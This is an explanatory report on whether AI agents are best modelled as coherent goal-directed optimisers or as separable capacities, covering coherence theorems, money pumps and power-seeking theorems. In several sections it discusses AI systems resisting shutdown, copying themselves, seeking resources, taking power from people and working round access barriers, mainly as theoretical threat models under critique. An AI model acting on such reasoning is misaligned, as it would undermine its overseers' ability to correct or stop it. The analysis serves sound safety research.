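# When to model AI agents as coherent goal-directed optimisers and when as combinations of separate capacities

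## What are the two ways of picturing an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions, in other software or in the physical world, to bring about some result. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program might read the files, edit them, run the tests and try something else when a test fails. Researchers who want to predict how such systems will behave, and how they might go wrong, have tended to use one of two pictures. The coherent-optimiser picture treats an AI as a single system whose actions all serve one stable set of goals. The capacities picture treats agency as a set of parts, such as goals, planning and the means to act, that can vary independently and be supplied by different systems. The choice of picture affects whether researchers expect a capable AI to resist being switched off, for instance, and so which precautions they think are worth taking.

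### What an agent consists of

Most current AI agents are built around a language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers first train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Goals Without Authors*, published by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, cites work by Margaret Li and colleagues for the claim that this second stage moves a model away from reproducing the full range of human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent.

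On its own, a language model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, the software and procedures that connect models, memory and tools into one working system. The scaffolding sends the model a description of the task, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, such as running a program or searching for a page, sends back the result, and repeats. The goal mostly comes from outside the system. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a passenger names the destination of a driverless car and an engineer names the job for a coding agent, while the system works out sub-goals and plans.

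Economics has an older and more abstract notion of an agent, the expected-utility maximiser. It gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk, imagines an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and toss a fair coin, giving it one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so a maximiser gives up the apple. Doubling all the utilities would change none of its choices. By definition, a maximiser can value anything and only has to choose as if it had done the sum.

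### The coherent-optimiser picture

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early, blunt version of this picture. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, regardless of what the goal is or what kind of program pursues it. His running example was a chess robot. An unplugged robot plays no more chess, so even without a programmed fear of death, it would rate almost any action that keeps it running above one that lets someone unplug it. For similar reasons, it would favour copying itself onto other machines, acquiring resources and protecting its goal from edits. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

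The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this picture into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence. If both are true, an observer can forecast something about a very capable agent while knowing almost nothing about its final goal, which is a large part of the picture's appeal. These forecasts also depend on conditions. For example, Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a goal that extends some way into the future.

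More recent arguments are based on what long tasks require. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, uses the chess program Stockfish as its example. Stockfish always plays to win, and it changes its tactics at once when a plan fails. MIRI's researchers think large real-world projects require the same combination of a fixed goal and flexible tactics, so they expect it in any AI that can reliably finish such projects. This report calls that combination goal-directedness, the degree to which a system steers towards an outcome and finds new routes when obstacles appear. The term implies nothing about feelings. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, borrows an image from Yudkowsky: nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out its oranges, crawled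 to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

### The capacities picture

The engineer Eric Drexler objects to starting from the picture of AI as a rational, utility-directed agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) traces that picture to an idealised model of human decision makers, and proposes looking instead at how developers produce AI and what tasks it performs. On this view, agents are one class of AI product among many. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which handles hundreds of languages and multilingual puns better than any human translator but is still a translation app. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler for more than a decade, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one of the foundations of this outlook.

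The same suspicion applies inside an agent. Suppose a traveller has to reach the airport by nine. The traveller supplies the goal, a phone supplies knowledge of the traffic (situational awareness) and a route (planning capacity), and a taxi supplies the means to get there (implementation capacity). Together they steer towards the airport very effectively, although the phone, which does most of the planning, has no destination of its own. A person walking to the corner shop has all four in one body, and in practice nobody can separate them. Such a person is a unitary agent. In the capacities picture, unitary agents are possible, but they are only one arrangement among many that people might build.

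Drexler's later essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, explains why people intuitively picture AI as a coherent goal-directed agent. Every intelligence that people had met before AI came from evolution, which selects whole organisms for survival. Developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for usefulness, so Drexler expects no foundational survival drive to appear by default. The essay grants that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments from instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions are met. But it places the heavier burden of proof on the opposing side, which it says must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, whereas Drexler need only show that some designs do not. This seems too generous to Drexler's side. Omohundro wrote of "almost every" sufficiently powerful system and MIRI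 of a "strong default", which are claims about likelihood. Proving that a steerable design exists would also leave open whether anyone will choose to build it.

### Unity, goals and consistency

Much of the disagreement conflates three questions: whether the system is one unit or several, whether it has goals of its own, and whether its choices are consistent. The textbook maximiser is a single unit with its own goals and perfectly consistent choices, so people can easily mistake evidence of one property for evidence of the others. But ordinary systems can have some of these properties without the others.

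A company's conduct over a decade may fit the goal of making money rather well, even though the company consists of many people, some of whom compete for budget or would rather work elsewhere. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can be made up of agents and also be capable of agency itself. A distractible person is the reverse case, a single agent whose conduct doesn't fit one goal well. Such a person may sit down to do the accounts and end up reorganising the bookshelf, or resolve at night to get up early and decide in the morning not to.

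A system can also be consistent without having goals. For example, a translation program might always return the same output for the same input. Drexler points out that a fixed function like this cannot violate the conditions economists place on rational choice, yet it doesn't steer the world toward any outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. For any history of behaviour, however aimless, there is a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others, so consistency in this sense does not imply goal-directedness.

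A driverless taxi is strongly goal-directed but, in the relevant sense, has no goal of its own. It will find a way round a closed road, but each passenger sets a new destination. A forecast of what a system will do depends on where its goal comes from and how long it lasts, as well as how strongly the system pursues it.

Consistent parts may even add up to an inconsistent whole. Omohundro remarks that a conflict between two or more local rationalities often causes irrationality in the larger system. This can happen when three people share a pizza. From most to least preferred, Ann ranks the toppings onion, pineapple, mushroom; Ben ranks them pineapple, mushroom, onion; and Cat ranks them mushroom, onion, pineapple. Each ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences by majority vote are circular, with onion beating pineapple (Ann and Cat), pineapple beating mushroom (Ann and Ben) and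 mushroom beating onion (Ben and Cat).

Unity is the hardest of these properties to identify in software. Drexler offers a practical sign that there are several agents, which is that an outsider can choose to consult one or its competitor. A model that treats them as a single entity leaves out that choice. Bostrom, whose arguments otherwise support the coherent-optimiser picture, suggested that programs able to copy themselves and swap memories might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. An observer might then do better to count them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

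### Three senses of coherence

The word "coherence" causes trouble of its own, because writers use it for at least three things.

In decision theory, coherence means having consistent preferences. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings. They would pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then trade pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. The coherence theorems generalise from cases like this.

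Coherence can also mean consistent errors across repeated runs. If a model is given the same sum a hundred times and answers 41 every time when the correct answer is 42, its errors are perfectly coherent. They would not be if its wrong answers were scattered on both sides of 42. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from this variation between runs rather than from a steady bias.

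The remaining sense is sustained effort on a long task. MIRI's example is writing a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, where the author must still be following the plan of the first volume several books later.

Evidence that an agent is coherent in one sense is only weak evidence that it is coherent in another. For example, an agent that gives up at the first obstacle on every run makes very consistent errors but shows no sustained effort.

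### The intentional stance

Another worry is that describing a machine as having goals is a mistake. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, raises this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post says that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could undoubtedly do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

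To take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what they recommend. Dennett proposed that the stance is justified if the predictions come out right and simpler methods would not have given them. A lectern fails this test, since everyone already knows it will stay where it is. A thermostat is a marginal case, because one can say that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees, but when the room overheats a repairer looks for a physical fault such as a loose wire. In *The Road to Wanting*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares set a low bar, attributing "wantlike" behaviour to thermostats and amoebas but not to rocks.

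Chess programs easily meet this test because, according to *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* on the same site, the best way to predict a strong one is to ask which move would make it most likely to win. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives a similar defence of explanations such as "Stockfish is trying to protect its king". He applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that it helps to say Amazon "wants" something even if no individual there has the feeling. So we can take the stance without assuming that the system is a single unified agent or claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

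The stance is easier to apply to a chess engine than to an agent built on a language model. We know Stockfish's goal is to win, so we only have to predict its move. With a language-model agent, we also have to guess the goal. It might be to follow the user's instruction, to get a high score from whatever grades the model, or to reproduce a pattern of behaviour from the training text, and each guess leads to a different forecast. Forecasters who revise the goal after every surprise can make it fit any behaviour, so it no longer helps them predict what the agent will do.

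Under Dennett's test, the choice between the two pictures depends on which systems, tasks and stretches of time each one predicts well. Suppose a coding agent lacks permission to open a file that it needs. The coherent-optimiser picture predicts that it will look for another way in, and that it will do much the same next week in different software. On the capacities picture, the forecast depends on which instruction supplied the goal, whether the model registers that the barrier is deliberate, and which accounts the scaffolding lets it use. If the goal is stable and the agent has many ways to reach it, the two forecasts agree and the coherent-optimiser one takes far less work. The forecasts differ if rewording an instruction or removing one tool is enough to make the agent stop and ask.

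## Why would a capable AI act like a single optimiser?

Two theoretical arguments support modelling a capable AI as a coherent optimiser, where "coherent" means having consistent preferences. The coherence argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will needlessly give up things it values, so a sufficiently capable agent should end up choosing like an expected-utility maximiser. The instrumental convergence argument is that such an agent will have reason to gather power, more or less whatever its goals are. Writers often treat these as one argument, but an agent could choose with perfect consistency and have no use for power.

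### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which agents fit the expected-utility formula. They considered choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out their four conditions, or axioms. In plain words they are:

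1. Completeness. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
2. Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
4. Continuity. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

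The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The fruit-trading agent described earlier has utilities of 2 for an orange, 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a plum, and these numbers can be worked out from its preferences over lotteries. The agent finds an apple exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of an orange with a plum otherwise, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. On a scale where the orange scores 1 and the plum 0, the apple therefore scores 1/3. Asking similar questions about other outcomes recovers the whole utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. For a hundred outcomes, the function is a list of only a hundred numbers, but it describes the agent's preferences over 4,950 pairs and infinitely many lotteries.

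The theorem gives no reason to expect that a real agent, human or artificial, will satisfy the axioms.

### The money pump

The usual reason is that agents who break the axioms lose out, like the person who paid to swap pizza slices in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with B and 100 units. A trader offers to swap its B for A, then A for C, then C for B, charging 1 unit each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with B again, but only 97 units. After ten cycles it has 70 units, and after thirty-three it has 1. Each trade was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, but it would have done better to refuse them all.

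In decision theory, a strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley reconstructs the coherence argument in three steps: (1) unless an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies; (2) sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies; (3) therefore, they will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. People who use the argument usually go on to infer that these agents will be goal-directed, seek resources and resist correction.

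### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to that last inference, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his objection before replying to it. Take any system at all, such as a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, and define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

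U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the system would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's actual behaviour is certain to score 1 and any departure scores 0, so the robot maximises expected utility. This works only if the utility function scores whole histories. If each matching twitch earned a point, the robot might score higher by breaking the pattern once to stop someone unplugging it, since it could then collect points for longer.

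Knowing only that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do. The same construction can also explain away an apparent money pump. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The axioms place no limit on what counts as an outcome, so an agent that went from B to A to C and back to B may have wanted to go through that sequence.

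The coherence argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent cares about fairly simple results, such as how much money it has, rather than exact histories. This may well be true of the AI systems people build, but the evidence for it has to come from facts about developers and training, which the theorem doesn't include.

### Three replies

One way to give the theorem content is to count only utility functions that are simple enough to help with prediction. Suppose two computer programs forecast what the twitching robot will do. The short one just prints "twitch". The long one models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that best fits a utility function describing all the robot's twitches. Both programs make the same forecasts, so the long one's extra steps add nothing. For a strong chess engine, however, "it plays whatever most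 helps it win" is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the shortest description that still predicts it treats it as a maximiser.

This is Dennett's test in a more mathematical form, and it separates the chess engine from the robot. It's weaker as an argument about danger, because the easiest way to predict something depends partly on what the observer knows. People who don't understand laptops may find it easiest to think of theirs as wanting things, but that's no reason to expect it to gather resources. Applying the test to a new kind of AI also requires knowing a lot about how it behaves, which is what the forecaster hoped to learn from the theory.

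Grace replies instead that Shah's construction proves only that a maximiser could behave in any way, while a forecaster wants to know which behaviours are likely. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on ones an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes they can't attend. The program might have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, but if it actually has separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

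Grace thinks coherence pressure could act through the agent revising itself, its makers revising it, or competition with less wasteful agents. She guesses that an agent that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve, and is very unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It would then work against itself less often, and so push harder in one direction. If she is right, this pressure usually makes an agent more goal-directed.

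It is unclear how strong the pressure is. According to AI Impacts, it changes an agent from within only if the agent detects the inconsistency, expects a loss large enough to matter, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. An agent won't necessarily treat the loss as a reason to change. The agent in the money pump approved of every trade, so it could conclude that it had spent its money well.

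Humans are not an encouraging precedent, as Grace admits, because they persistently break the Independence axiom in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options have an 89% chance of nothing in place of an 89% chance of $1 million, which under Independence should not affect which option people prefer. Natural selection has not removed this pattern in a few hundred thousand years, although engineers can change software much faster.

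Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Grace's post that a probabilistic version of the argument won't help until someone explains what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but a footnote in her post identifies them by the actions they tend to produce, and Shah's construction applies to any definition based on behaviour. Ngo compares utility to a video game character's health points. We may be able to prove that more health points are always better in a certain class of games, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a major advance. Ngo accepted that use, but thought such a system would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver.

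Utility functions may be enough to forecast what a finished agent will do with a large sum of money, even if they are little help in understanding the network that produces its choices.

In their exchange under the post, Shah and Grace both accept that coherence pressure could turn an agent with weak or conflicting goals into one with firmer goals. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, and gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a doubtful case. Training could give a system goals, since a developer who rewards it for results penalises it for acting without making progress, but which goals training produces is an empirical question.

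### Incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes the first step of the coherence argument. He reviewed the results that writers cite as coherence theorems and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems derive a utility function from axioms and don't involve losses. The Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

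Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four. However, his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so the case for those three depends on the case for Completeness.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, which differ from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. But a person with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with such a gap will still choose something when it has to, but that doesn't make its preferences complete.

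An agent with a gap in its preferences could lose money through a series of trades, but its preferences don't force it to make them. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between those and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing something the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that the policy protects the agent from every possible money pump for Completeness. He also gives a proof that it never makes the agent act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the trades on offer and its own later choices. *Beyond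 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal choice rule by Petersen that also makes agents with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps.

John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. This rule also keeps the agent from losing the dollar in the case above. But if the agent starts with only the egg, and could swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, the rule makes it miss a free dollar. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg.

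Gustafsson has a stronger money pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to take the losing path. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Thornley replies that a forecast about AI requires a different premise, that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they have turned down. Any agent that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample to that premise, and an agent with incomplete preferences has good reason to follow the policy.

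Readers of the post objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and one asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another objection was that an AI might break the axioms only in some trivial situation that never arises. No utility function would represent it exactly, but it would act like a maximiser in every situation it actually faced. Thornley replied that he was denying the modest claim that every agent who isn't a maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

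The objection about trivial violations seems right for forecasting. An agent that follows Thornley's policy can even be hard to tell from a maximiser during a single series of trades, because once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as though it had always preferred the album. The gap in its preferences shows when small payments don't change its choice. This could matter a great deal if one option is to let people switch it off, because an agent with a gap between that option and the alternatives might not accept even a small loss to prevent the shutdown.

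Maximising may also not be worth the effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving like a maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent with limited time to think may do better by its own standards if it tolerates a few inconsistencies.

### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

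Suppose that a capable AI does end up as a coherent maximiser. It still needn't want power, because that depends on what it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from a claim about what would help an agent achieve its goals to a claim about what the agent will pursue. An argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim still, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. With its assumptions written out, the argument might go as follows:

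1. The system has a final goal that concerns how the world turns out.
2. It chooses actions for their effect on that goal, including effects a long way off.
3. For most such goals, more power (money, computers, continued operation, open options) makes success more likely.
4. The system can recognise chances to gain power, and expects the benefit to exceed the cost.
5. It values nothing else enough to hold it back.
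6. Its goal is so large that it would keep benefiting from more power, even after it had to take that power from people.
7. Therefore the system will try to take power from people.

The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to agents with a final goal, which excludes a phone that plans a traveller's route to the airport. It also covers only a "wide variety" of goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain this limit by noting that resources are of little help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

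Premise 2 requires a long horizon, because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. For example, suppose an agent processes ten invoices a day and could double its output by spending one day getting access to a second computer. With N days left, it can process 10N invoices without the second computer and 20(N − 1) with it, so getting access increases the total only when N is greater than 2. If the agent cares only about today's invoices, it has no reason to look for a second computer.

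The size of the goal also affects how much a system gains from acquiring more resources. If only fifty invoices are in the queue, a third computer adds little and a thousandth adds practically nothing. A maximiser might still want a few spare machines to raise its chance of finishing from 99% to 99.9%, but the gains soon become smaller than the cost of getting them. By contrast, a system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible never runs out of uses for money. Bales and colleagues suggest it could hire research assistants or pay for more computing.

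Thorstad focuses on the agent's other values. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Anyone arguing for the catastrophic conclusion has to show that AI agents will lack such restraints almost entirely.

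Defenders of the argument reply that training may well fail to instil those restraints. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned, and the argument depends on an AI that puts far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment. He describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But recognising a monstrous plan when someone describes it is weak evidence of how a system would act halfway through a long task, when nobody is asking about the plan.

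### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals favour power. Thorstad explains their model in a simplified form. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward, R, in each. It multiplies rewards one step ahead by a discount factor γ, rewards two steps ahead by γ², and so on. If γ is close to 0 the agent cares almost entirely about the present, and if γ is close to 1 it cares about the distant future nearly as much. The power of a state s is then:

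Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward from acting optimally from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, so only its ability to shape the future counts. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They also proved that moving towards the larger set of options is at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the two actions lead to places the agent couldn't otherwise reach. "More options" means that the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from the other, after relabelling. "Most" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in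 every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in either state or move between them. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states, and a patient agent will always head for the 3. The 3 is in the room in four of the six cases and at shutdown in the other two. If the room had nine states, the best reward would be at shutdown in only one case in ten.

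The theorems don't cover taking resources from people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking power over them, but doesn't show that an AI would seek such power in the first place.

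Thorstad's best objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has five states and the room has two, shuffling the rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland five times out of seven, so entering Dreamland is now the best choice under most reward functions. Perhaps real agents would behave like this, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe. More likely, a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them all as it would treat being off. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do, and the original result about shutdown also loses much of its force. Thorstad also doubts that we learn much about a particular agent from what most versions of it with shuffled rewards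 would do.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, using a different formal model, thinks that some of the proposed subgoals are convergent but that the case for power is lacking. Like Turner and colleagues, he finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also warns against making power useful by definition, as happens if it simply means the ability to get what you want at no cost.

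Gallow's results depend on drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires. Bales and colleagues think this is a weakness, one he shares with the people he criticises. Developers don't choose goals at random, so the relevant question is whether power would serve the goals that real systems end up with, which may be quite unlike a typical possible goal.

### Power in general decision problems

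Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the thesis without assuming that rewards add up over time or that the environment is of a particular kind. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcomes. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he is sceptical of the money-pump arguments for expecting them to.

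In this setting, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Suppose one position lets it have tea, and another lets it have tea or coffee. An agent that prefers coffee will take the wider choice. An agent that prefers tea won't mind either way, so it might as well toss a coin. If we know nothing about its tastes, there is a 75% chance that it will take the wider choice. Tarsney proves more generally that a random agent is more likely than not to pick a position that offers everything the other does and something more.

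He gets a stronger result for positions that extend an agent's abilities in every direction. More money might do this if it raised the agent's chance of success from 60% to 90% whatever it was trying to achieve. The random agent then picks the stronger position with probability 1. It will also take risks to get there. If the stronger position is worth 0.9 to it, the weaker one 0.6 and failure 0, it will accept any risk of failure below one in three.

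Survival and information count as forms of power on this account. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have had if destroyed. Similarly, an agent can always ignore free information.

In real choices, one position rarely offers every option that the other does. Someone who runs a laboratory can do things that someone who runs a bank can't, and vice versa. Tarsney tries a looser definition, which compares the sizes of two sets of options after relabelling the outcomes, but it yields only the weaker result that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position. He also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. To predict a choice between unranked options, a forecaster has to know something about what the agent wants.

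He expects the thesis to be more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost anything, including nearly everything the alternatives offer, so the comparison becomes easy again. This makes the theory hard to test safely, because its predictions are vaguest for the modest opportunities that researchers can safely give an agent and clearest in situations where a mistake might be impossible to undo.

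### A conditional forecast

The theory supports a prediction about systems that already have far-reaching goals. If an AI cares about how the world turns out over a long period, would keep benefiting from more resources and has a realistic way to get them, we should expect it to seek power unless its other values restrain it.

Suppose two agents are built on the same language model. One has to book a flight by this evening. The other has to maximise the value of an investment fund over ten years, and can open accounts and hire staff. If a payment page fails, the booking agent has a reason to try a different page, but not to acquire a data centre. The fund agent has a use for nearly any resource it can get, and we can tell this from its instructions alone. Some developers may even deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, in which case, Bales and colleagues note, the danger no longer depends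 on instrumental convergence.

The forecast doesn't estimate how common such systems will be. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report on power-seeking AI set out much of the modern argument, thinks goals are so useful for complex tasks that developers will build them in or training will produce them unintentionally. Drexler thinks advanced AI can do without goals in the relevant sense. The coherence theorems can't settle that disagreement, because they start with an agent that already has preferences.

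## Into which capacities can agency be divided?

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas proposed the best-known way of dividing up agency. The example of the traveller going to the airport uses their four parts: goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity.

### Four parts and what joins them

On this account, a goal is anything the agent acts to achieve, and it doesn't need a utility function. Developers can write the goal as an instruction. They can also train a classifier to sort outcomes into approved and disapproved, then tell the system to seek outcomes the classifier would label as approved. The goal may also be implicit in a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which case nobody can read it directly.

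Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest thinking of planning capacity as a function. It takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that serves the goal reasonably well:

action = Plan(situation, goal)

Google Maps is a function of this kind for journeys.

Scaffolding joins the parts by determining what information passes between them and in what form. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the word more broadly than most engineers do. In their sense, an ordinary chat window counts as scaffolding because it carries a person's goal to a model and the model's plan back to the person.

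They expect every effective agent, unitary or not, to have all four parts in some form. They make no strong claim about how easy or useful it would be to build agents that keep the parts separate.

### Five ways to book a trip

Suppose Ruth wants to be at a wedding in Lisbon by noon on Saturday. An AI could be involved in at least five ways.

An AI used as a planning advisor supplies only the capacity to plan. For example, Ruth looks up fares, types them into a chatbot along with her budget and her dislike of night flights, and asks what to do. She supplies the goal and the facts, and she pays for the ticket. People use coaches and therapists in a similar way, and a good coach sets aside their own goals and works towards the client's.

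A planning oracle supplies situational awareness too. Ruth says only where she has to be and when. The system has the timetables and the news of Friday's rail strike, and it tells her which ticket to buy, but she buys it herself. Management consultants often work like this, as do doctors who examine a patient and prescribe treatment to take at home. The party taking the advice needn't be much of an agent. A listed company has a legal goal, shareholder value, and can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, but its board provides the situational awareness and the planning.

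With an agentic tool, the AI carries out the task. Ruth has decided to fly on Friday and tells a program to book a seat for under €200. The flight she wanted is full, so the program picks a later one, fills in the forms and pays with her card. It supplies implementation capacity, plus enough planning and local knowledge to deal with the full flight. Ruth supplies the goal and the wider context, including why she can't leave on Saturday. Chai and Railton describe an agent with more latitude. Asked to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening, it also chooses the film, using listings, reviews and what it has learned about the user's tastes.

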